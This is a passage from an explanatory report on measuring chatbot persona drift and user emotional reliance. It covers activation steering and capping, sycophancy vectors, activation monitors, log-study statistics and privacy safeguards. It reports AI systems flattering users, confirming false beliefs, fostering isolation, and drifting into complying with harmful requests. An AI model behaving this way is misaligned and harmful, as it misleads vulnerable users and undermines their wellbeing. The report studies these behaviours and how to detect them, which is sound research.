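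The regression can't settle the question, though. The change in score is this reply's position minus the previous reply's, and the latest message is a poor predictor of the previous reply's position. In a model with no momentum, position would depend only on the latest message and noise. If that message explained 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of neighbouring messages correlated at about 0.56, it would explain just 10% of the change, the same share that Lu and colleagues found.

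But a model whose drift carries over from earlier turns could produce similar figures. Someone who is confiding at turn 12 was probably confiding at turn 11, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Some of the 53% to 77% may also only reflect how easy it is to tell a coding question from a personal disclosure.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models follow the conversation. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious. On questions about consciousness, the model's activations swung back and forth along this direction as the script switched sides. In another test, replaying a conversation that Gemma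 hadn't written had much the same effect as holding a similar one with Gemma itself, so the effect didn't depend on the model's own replies. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to whatever role the conversation gives it.

Models may differ in how quickly they shift persona. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, split activations into thousands of narrow features and found two that switch on when Gemma 3 4B plays a character or tells a story. One was active in 4.3% of samples where the model was answering as itself, but this rose to 23% for some messages expressing stress. The replies could then turn theatrical, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so gradually over several turns.

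A direct test would be to send Dana's message from the fifteenth turn to the same model in a new session. If the reply scores the same as the one in the long conversation, the model is responding only to that message. If it scores closer to the default, the earlier turns have also shifted the model. The message would have to make sense on its own, since "she did it again" means little without the history.

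A model that only follows Dana's lead can still do harm, because each reply affects what Dana writes next. Researchers should also score the user's messages. If they record only the model's scores, they could mistake a change of subject for a change of persona.

### Harmful replies and how to prevent them

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position predicts harmful replies. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to put models in 2,750 starting positions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the Assistant end rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended on the role, and a model playing a demon complied more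 often than one playing an angel at a similar distance. A position far from the Assistant end is a good reason to read a conversation, but many such conversations will be harmless.

The researchers assigned the roles in that experiment. The evidence that models move away on their own comes from a few case studies in which a person or another model acted as a vulnerable user. In one, Qwen's score fell slowly as the model promised an increasingly isolated user that it would always be there, and it never suggested that the user talk to anyone else.

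The proposed remedy, activation capping, stops the score from falling below a floor, τ:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the toy example, suppose the floor τ is 7. The reply about Dana's sister scored 4.6, which is 2.4 too low, so the formula adds 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to its activations. They become (6.44, 3.92), which scores exactly 7. The other two replies are already above the floor, so they don't change. Lu and colleagues had to do this at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

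When users assigned the model a role to elicit harmful replies, capping reduced those replies by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). It didn't lower scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped models still offered support but also encouraged the user to turn to other people.

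These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers compared many settings and chose the best using the same kinds of test. They also set the floor near the average score of a default reply, so capping presumably alters many ordinary replies slightly. Four tests can't measure every change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. Capping should have fewer side effects than constant steering, but a company would want to know whether capping had made its model worse at fiction or less funny.

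### Measuring one trait at a time

Capping may not help with Dana's main problem, which is a chatbot that agrees with her about her colleague. Validating people is part of the default persona in some models. Danilov and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model validate the user's emotions. The feature was active in at least 99.5% of samples, including those where the model answered as itself. A chatbot could therefore flatter Dana every evening while staying at the Assistant end of the axis.

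To detect this, researchers need a direction for sycophancy itself. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of replies, as in the toy example. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait, strengthen or suppress it, and check whether further training has changed it.

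*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering a model with Lu and colleagues' role vectors, using roles such as sceptic and judge, reduces sycophancy about as well as a vector made specifically for that purpose.

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed users persona scores while they chatted. They made vectors in Llama 3.1 8B for six traits, including empathy, romance and sycophancy, and calculated each score just before the model began its reply. To check the scores, they wrote instructions asking for each trait at ten levels. The scores closely followed the requested levels, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait.

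The scores were less sensitive to what users said, at least for sycophancy. Messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages didn't make the model more sycophantic, or the vector detects sycophancy well only when someone has asked for it. Anyone planning to use the score to monitor flattery would need to know which.

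In the main experiment, 246 people had two ten-minute chats with a chatbot. During the second, some saw live scores for the chatbot's traits, some saw a single reading taken before the chat, and the rest saw none. People with live scores judged the traits more accurately than those with the single reading, by 0.32 standard deviations. However, accuracy was measured as closeness to the scores, which the live-score group had just been watching. A fairer test would compare people's judgements with those of independent readers who had seen only the conversation.

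### When the score and the behaviour disagree

Ding and colleagues tried to undo drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it along the Assistant Axis. After part of a real coding session, they pushed the model's activations back towards the Assistant end, using three doses of steering and an unsteered comparison. The projection onto the axis recovered as intended, but the replies' score for sounding like an assistant fell by 0.24 points out of 3. Across the doses, the score and the projection had a correlation of −0.80.

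With only four dose levels, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. The team also steered a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed several for capping to work. Nor did the team check whether steering had made the replies less fluent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the axis, but it is a good reason to check a model's replies after an intervention, even when its activations look normal again.

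The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the direction that had originally marked true answers marked false ones on questions about that subject. It still worked for basic science questions, so testing the monitor on general knowledge halfway through would have missed the change. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If the Assistant Axis behaves similarly, a score of 5 at turn 40 may not mean what it meant at turn 1. Researchers can check this by having people rate some late replies about the conversation's subject and comparing the ratings with the scores.

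All these methods need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies have this access for their own models, but Dana and most people who might want to audit her chatbot don't. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers a substitute for closed models that lets users define the kinds of drift they want to catch. It works from text alone, so it can't detect a change that hasn't yet shown up in the text.

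None of these studies followed a real relationship for weeks. Lu and colleagues used simulated users and stopped after 15 turns. None of their three models was among the most capable, and none was trained to reason before answering. Researchers could study longer relationships with an open-weight model by running saved conversations through it again, so they wouldn't need to record activations at the time. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed activations with the originals, using monitors trained to detect, among other things, when a model had changed its answer to fit a user's hint. The monitors worked almost as well on activations from replaying the exact text.

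The monitors were less accurate, however, when the messages were paraphrased. A monitor's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen case of the behaviour above a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The monitors scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the original text, slightly lower when only the formatting changed, and 0.87 to 0.91 on paraphrased messages. A researcher who rewrites Dana's messages to hide who she is should therefore run the monitors on the originals first.

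## What conversation logs show and what they miss

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Logs on this scale cover far more conversations than any trial, and they record what people do when no researcher has asked them to chat. They can show how often people confide in a chatbot and, if the company links conversations to users, whether one person confides more in May than in March. But a user's log contains nothing about her calls to her sister unless she mentions them, and it has no weekly measure of her loneliness.

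### How a log study works

Researchers draw a sample of conversations, have a classifier label each one, check some of the labels against people's judgements, and compute how common each label is. The checking matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a sample of 100,000 show emotional reliance. A classifier detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others by mistake:

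| | Show reliance | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

This classifier labels 99% of conversations correctly, but 92% of its flags are false alarms. The researchers would report a rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

Such errors can hide drift or make it appear where there is none. If emotional reliance doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, perhaps because users had started to write more effusively about everything, the number of flags would rise by 18% with no change in reliance.

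A simple formula corrects the rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But the researchers have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If they thought it was 0.9%, they would estimate a true rate of 0.2%, twice the right answer. Measuring it to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 hand-labelled conversations. Researchers can instead read a sample of the flagged conversations and count the real cases, as Moore and colleagues did with messages flagged for violent thoughts. This takes less work, but it can't show how many cases the classifier missed.

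### Emotional use of ChatGPT

The best-known log study of emotional use comes from OpenAI and MIT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers and ran them on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence. Each narrower classifier runs only if a related broad one flags the conversation, and checks for a detail such as the user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name.

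In part of their work, Phang and colleagues flagged a whole conversation if any one message in it was flagged. This makes long conversations look more emotional than they are. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per message, a ten-message conversation has a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake, and a hundred-message one has a 39% chance. If Dana's conversations only got longer, she would seem to be drifting. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for length.

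The study focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, which the team expected to encourage emotional use. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of heavy users, which they compared with randomly chosen voice users. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. Among the roughly 400 respondents who chatted mostly in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, though people chose whether to answer the survey.

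OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotional use was heavily concentrated in a small group of users. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users who chatted mostly in English, a typical classifier for emotional use flagged fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, if any. Rates climbed steeply in the top tenth, and for a few people they passed 50%. The paper points out that an average across the platform could easily miss what happens to such a small group.

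#### Three months of heavy use

Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line to those daily shares. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, about half the group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a few sloped upwards.

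Some of that small number of users may not have drifted, because a line can rise by chance. If a person's daily share varies randomly by 20 percentage points around a constant average, a line through 14 evenly spaced days will still rise by more than 17 points about one time in six. Shuffling the order of each person's days and refitting the lines would show how many rises to expect by chance.

The decreases are ambiguous too. Some may be regression to the mean, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. The share of emotional conversations can also fall while their number rises. If Dana has 10 emotional conversations out of 40 in one month and 15 out of 100 in the next, her share drops from 25% to 15% even though she confides 50% more often.

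#### The latest figures

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's most recent estimate of emotional reliance. Chatterji and colleagues report 700 million weekly users for July 2025, so 0.15% would be about a million people. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

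Newer data don't update this figure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last refreshed in October 2026, sorts messages by topic and by whether people are asking for information, requesting a task or expressing themselves. How much someone expresses doesn't show whether they rely on the chatbot, since a person who only asks questions may still rely on it.

Other OpenAI figures look much larger because they count something else:

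| What OpenAI counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% of messages |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| Requests for life advice | about 15% of conversations |

The 1.9% comes from Chatterji and colleagues, and the 15% comes from the internal document mentioned earlier. Faisal (2026) adds in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that nearly half of the conversations in that 15% concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. A graph of the two figures in order of publication would appear to show a sharp rise in emotional use, but the change in definition may account for all of it.

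### Distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs or away from their own values. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as that the user's colleagues are part of a conspiracy.
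- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** Claude makes personal decisions for the user, or scripts messages that the user sends unchanged.

The researchers rated the potential for distortion rather than whether it occurred, because a log rarely shows what someone believed or valued beforehand. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but above one in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

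The severe rates are shakier than the sample size suggests. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard, rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and only about 1,140 of those were severe. If the classifier had wrongly promoted just a tenth of the moderate cases, mistakes would account for more than half of the severe ones. (It could also have demoted some severe cases, which would push the rate the other way.)

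Some conversations showed that a distortion had already affected the user. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and typically acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. For privacy reasons, the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would also have missed regret expressed in a new one.

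Reality distortion usually grew within a conversation. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, much like Chandra and colleagues' simulated users. The way the researchers selected conversations explains some of this growth, since a conversation that starts normally and ends up distorted must get worse. But selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers chose conversations with the other two kinds of distortion in the same way, and most of those stayed at about the same level.

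#### Approval and the rise during 2025

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings might therefore notice when users sent messages they regretted but miss cases where they adopted false beliefs.

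In the same ratings, the share of interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise continued for months. People also brought more personal topics to Claude, but the share rose within those topics as well.

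Sharma and colleagues can't determine why the rate of distortion in rated interactions rose. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people may have started rating their conversations. Better models could also have raised the rate by making fewer mistakes, which would reduce the number of complaints. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated interactions contain distortion and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated interactions remain, and the 50 cases of distortion make up 6.25% of the total instead of 5%.

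### A changing population or changing people?

Even a real rise in the share of emotional conversations among all Claude users wouldn't show that any one of them had drifted. Suppose there are 1,000 users for whom 4% of conversations are emotional every month. If 1,000 newcomers join and 12% of their conversations are emotional, the overall rate doubles to 8% without any user changing, assuming everyone chats equally often.

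The overall rate can also stay flat while every user drifts. Suppose each user's rate climbs steadily from 4% to 8% over six months, after which the user leaves and a new user starting at 4% replaces them. If people join at a steady pace, the overall rate stays at 6%.

#### Copilot users barely changed

To separate the two, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. Their sample covers 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of the rest were probably new. They compared the first quarter of the days each person used Copilot with the last quarter. They also used a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track how use was changing across all users.

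Individual users changed little. Their sentences grew 6–10% longer, a rough sign that their requests became more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. Across the user population, these changes were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently from those who joined earlier. The difference between heavy and light users was about ten times as large as the change in individuals, and it was there from the start, so gradual change in heavy users doesn't explain it.

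This is good evidence that habits at work and in web searches are stable, but weaker evidence about attachment. Looking up simple facts made up 62% of tasks at the start of the period, and the study didn't measure dependence or emotional use. Averages could also hide people who changed in opposite directions. The measure of task completion was poor, since two people judging it agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked.

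The baseline could also hide early change, because the first quarter covers ten days for someone who used Copilot on 40 days. Hicke and Tomlinson cite another study in which people settled into ways of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations.

Chatterji and colleagues found almost the reverse for ChatGPT. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%, mostly because use changed within groups of people who had joined at the same time, and less because newcomers used ChatGPT differently. The number of work messages more than tripled, but personal use grew faster. The two studies covered different products and measured different things, so both may be right. But a group's average can shift even if no member's habits change, for example if people who use ChatGPT for work leave and the others stay.

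#### Data for outside researchers

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users and that much of the later material appeared to come from automated programs. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so a family sharing a connection could look like one person whose interests change often.

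Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. In an earlier Stanford study of Character.AI users (2025), 237 of 1,131 participants did so for an extra $20, giving the team 464,687 messages to compare with the donors' survey answers. People who share private conversations may differ from those who won't, and the researchers applied a correction for this. But they surveyed everyone only once, so the study can't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed.

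### The people who leave

Even when a study follows the same users, some bias remains because some of them stop using the system. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compares people with their own first 28 days and reports that they send 50% more messages a day after six months. Suppose half of new users increase their use by 50% and the other half quit. Use would then be up 50% among those who remain but down 25% across everyone who joined. OpenAI excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but it doesn't explain how it counted those who stopped later.

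Its sample also changes along the curve. The accounts were created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and the data end on 31 May, so only people who joined in roughly the first six or seven weeks could reach the six-month mark. OpenAI also reports that users doubled the number of different things they had tried, but this is a running total, which can't fall. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds of task people pursued in each quarter of their use, and found that the number fell by 10–30% as people settled into a few favourites.

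Whether a study finds drift from tool to companion can depend on whether it counts people who quit. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart. Among the 331 who still used chatbots at the second survey, the number who described theirs as some kind of companion rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Another 108 people had stopped using chatbots. If the same share of them had a companion at first, the share across all 439 people fell slightly, from about 52% to 49%. The 331 also tended to list more uses in their second description, which gave them more chances to mention companionship.

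Which percentage is more useful depends on the purpose. A company deciding how to treat its long-term users needs to know that more of them had come to see the chatbot as a companion. A parent wondering what will happen to a teenager who has just signed up needs the figure that includes people who quit, though Zhang's participants were all adults with at least a month's experience.

The study also found that people who used chatbots more intensely than others in the first survey tended to do so in the second (standardised coefficient 0.43), though this could be true even if everyone's use had halved. More intense use at the start predicted more companionship and more self-disclosure a year later, which fits the claim by Shi and colleagues that ordinary use gradually leads people into emotional use. But people who disclosed more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensely, which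 counts against the idea that confiding in chatbots keeps drawing people back. Half of the original sample had already used Character.AI for more than a year, however, so any such effect may have ended before the first survey.

People who kept up intense use had slightly lower wellbeing at the second survey, after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first. The effect of initial use through continued intense use was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of initial use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displaced time with other people, because heavier users reported less of it. But they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so it is unclear whether these users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer.

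Researchers can reduce survivorship bias by reporting how many people leave each month and drawing separate curves for people who stayed one, three and six months, so that departures can't shift the average within a curve. Hicke and Tomlinson similarly drew separate curves for light, medium and heavy users.

These curves still won't show why people left. If Dana's sister persuades her to give up the chatbot in June, her log will end at its most intense point. It would end the same way if she had switched to a rival chatbot and was confiding in it every night. One question when someone closes an account, or a short survey a month after their last message, could distinguish the two cases.

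## Following one user over time without invading privacy

To find out whether a user named Dana confides in her chatbot more in May than in March, someone has to link her conversations from those months. That produces a dated record of her quarrels, bad nights and suspicions about a colleague. An employer or a blackmailer could learn far more from this record than from any one conversation, so tracking drift to protect Dana also puts her privacy at risk.

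Sharma and colleagues ran into this conflict in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they studied distortion in particular situations rather than gradual loss of ability. They couldn't tell whether the roughly 1,140 conversations they rated as severe for reality distortion came from 1,140 people or from 100 people who had about 11 each. They also argue that small distortions compound, because people act on them and end up in situations that reflect them. Testing that would require following the same person across conversations.

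### From group summaries to whole histories

The least intrusive option is to publish only what large groups of conversations have in common. Sharma's team did this with Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wants, leaving out names and other private details.
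2. The program turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts using Clio see the summaries and the size of each group, but never the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

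In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A question like "How does this user depend on Claude?" would be especially risky. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small, so researchers should always allow the answer "nothing notable".

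Each Clio study draws a new random sample, so Clio could show that conversations about family quarrels became more common between March and May, but not that a particular user had started having them. The new samples are partly a safeguard, since they make it hard to identify someone by combining several studies. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules if it ever supported longitudinal research.

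Clio's filters don't guarantee privacy, even when conversations aren't linked. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system. Privacy experts at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the results Anthropic had published and couldn't identify any user, but they worked only from those results, so their audit didn't test every kind of attack.

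#### Linked records under a code number

The next option is to store each user's conversations together under a code instead of a name. Hicke and Tomlinson did this with nearly 12,000 Copilot users. Software removed details such as email addresses before the analysis, and the researchers reported only averages over more than 200 people. This was enough to show that most people's habits barely changed in six months.

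The same precaution would hide rare kinds of drift. If 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a sample of 11,905 would contain about 18. Reporting on 200 such people would require a sample of about 133,000. Replacing a name with a code number also gives limited protection when the text is revealing. Anyone who knows Dana could recognise her from mentions of a furniture wholesaler, a sister and a colleague who takes credit for other people's work.

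#### A score that stays on the phone

A program on Dana's own device could read her conversations, calculate a weekly score and show it only to her. It could also follow her from one company's chatbot to another's, which neither company can do. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes software, light enough to run on a user's device, that disguises private details in a message before sending it to a chatbot. This software doesn't measure dependence, and a program that did would probably need more computing power. Such a program would also leave a sensitive score on a device that a partner or parent might pick up.

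#### People who agree to take part

Researchers can study the conversations of a panel of consenting users and also ask them about the rest of their lives, as the 28-day trial of 981 ChatGPT users did. Only a design like this could connect Dana's late-night chats with her missed calls to her sister. Anthropic also interviews Claude users, and its terms allow it to analyse a participant's repeat interviews together to see how their views change. It may combine the answers with aggregated summaries of Claude use. The main drawback is that people may confide less in a chatbot if they know someone is studying their attachment to it.

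Donated histories are the most intrusive option, because people hand over months of conversations they didn't expect anyone else to read. But since those conversations took place before the study, knowing about it couldn't have changed what people wrote. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) paid people to donate at least six months of chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The histories contained a median of 364 sessions per person. The study used histories from 22 of the 281 eligible people.

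Min and colleagues used the donated chat histories to build simulated users, not to measure whether the donors had drifted. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an AI that remembered them, and went through a mental health crisis halfway. After the crisis, the AI's advice suited the user's stage of recovery less well than in matched conversations without a crisis, mostly because it recommended next steps too early. This is a good use of donated data because it tests a long relationship without putting anyone at risk. However, the simulated users are only approximations. Two researchers checked a sample of the facts that a model had extracted from the chats and judged 84% to be faithful.

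### Hiding one person in the numbers

Even a simple count can expose someone. Suppose a company reports that 11 people in a small town rely emotionally on its chatbot, and the number falls to 10 the week Dana closes her account. Anyone who knows she left can guess that she was one of the 11.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every published result, so that any result is almost as likely without Dana's data as with it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, which in its simplest form is:

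chance of a result with her data ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without her data

The same limit applies the other way round. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more privacy. With ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely with Dana's data as without it. If a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that Dana relied on her chatbot, the published counts could raise that to 23% at most. Budgets add up, so publishing two results with a budget of 0.5 each uses a total of 1.

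The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on whether "her data" means one conversation or all of them. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total budget of no more than 0.04, which is very strict. But that budget protects a single conversation. Someone with 200 conversations in the data would be guaranteed only a budget of 8, which allows a result to be nearly 3,000 times as likely with their data as without it. Few people would have that many in a random sample, but a study of drift would collect them on purpose, so it needs user-level privacy, which protects everything a user contributes.

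#### Twelve weeks with a budget of 1

Suppose that a company records one answer per user per week for 12 weeks: did this person's conversations show emotional reliance, yes or no? It wants to publish the weekly rate while keeping each user's total budget at 1. If it splits the budget evenly, each week gets 1/12. It adds Laplace noise, a standard choice for counts, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. One person can change a week's count by at most 1, so:

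scale of the noise = 1 ÷ (1/12) = 12 people

standard deviation = √2 × 12 ≈ 17 people

Dividing by the number of users gives the noise in the weekly rate:

| Users | Noise in the rate (standard deviation) | Users showing reliance, if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000017 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 users, the noise is larger than the rate of 0.001 that the company wants to measure. With a million users, the noise hardly matters, because the count would typically vary by about 32 people through chance anyway, nearly twice as much as the noise.

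A smaller company could do better by publishing less. It could compare each user's first and last weeks internally, count the people who went from "no" to "yes", and use its whole privacy budget to publish that number. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 1.4 people, so a count of 10 would stand out from it even with 10,000 users. This is also a better measure of drift, because it counts changes in individuals. But the company then couldn't publish anything else about the same answers without weakening the privacy guarantee.

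#### Keeping the answer from the company too

In all these examples, the company still holds Dana's linked record, and the noise protects her only from people who read the results. Her phone would have to add the noise itself to keep her answer from the company as well. With a budget of 1 for a single question, it could send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The company couldn't be sure Dana's "yes" was true, but it could estimate the overall rate by correcting for the expected number of false answers.

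This makes the estimate much less precise. Even with a million users, its standard deviation is about 0.00096, almost as large as a rate of one in 1,000. If the company added the noise centrally, the standard deviation would be 0.0000014. Scores on people's phones are a promising way to inform each user, but this imprecision makes them poorly suited to counting rare cases among all users.

### The record that memory already keeps

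Chatbots with memory already keep a linked record of each user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health information in about 21% of the conversations. The data also contained 7,051 memory entries from 766 users. About 95% of these entries followed a message that didn't ask ChatGPT to remember anything, and 41% contained health information.

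The 41% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly two-thirds of the health entries were details such as age, gender or occupation that a person gave as context for a health question. The same model also rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk, which is hard to reconcile with 41% of them containing health information. Only 135 entries, about 2%, mainly concerned stigmatised matters such as mental health or drug use.

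The 95% figure is more convincing, but it comes from searching the message just before each entry for phrases like "remember this", which could miss requests worded differently. People may also have been happy for ChatGPT to save things without asking. Still, when Zaman and Hoque tested the feature, the notice that memory had changed didn't always appear. The audit covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since introduced one that builds a profile of the user from many conversations in the background.

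These entries would be a poor measure of drift. Zaman and Hoque found that memory can turn a passing complaint into a lasting trait, so an entry saying that Dana sleeps badly might remain after she is sleeping well again. But the entries weaken the argument that linking conversations is too intrusive to consider. If a company links Dana's conversations to make its product more appealing, privacy is an odd reason to refuse to check whether the product is harming her. The company would still need a new justification for that check, because people who accept one use of a record haven't agreed to every other use.

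### Consent, and who sees a warning

A user who agrees to let a company use her chats to improve its models probably wouldn't expect it to later score how much she depends on the chatbot. The company should therefore ask for separate consent to that scoring, and ask again after a few months, when she has a better idea of what her conversations contain.

People can also share more than they realise when they rate a reply. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years. Dana's sister and colleague also appear throughout her chats, and nobody has asked for their consent. Researchers can't realistically get consent from everyone a user mentions, but they can remove those people's details before analysing the chats and avoid studying them.

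Relying on consent can also make dependence look rarer than it is. Suppose that 1% of users are dependent, and that 20% of them agree to take part in a study, compared with 50% of everyone else. The rate of dependence among participants would be 0.4%. Researchers could estimate this bias by comparing people who agree with people who decline on something less sensitive, such as hours of use.

#### From a score to a warning

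Someone has to decide who sees a high score. The case for telling another person is strongest when a life may be at stake. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A warning might have reached someone who could help. But people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and some would stop if they thought it might.

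OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or carer in advance. The company may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

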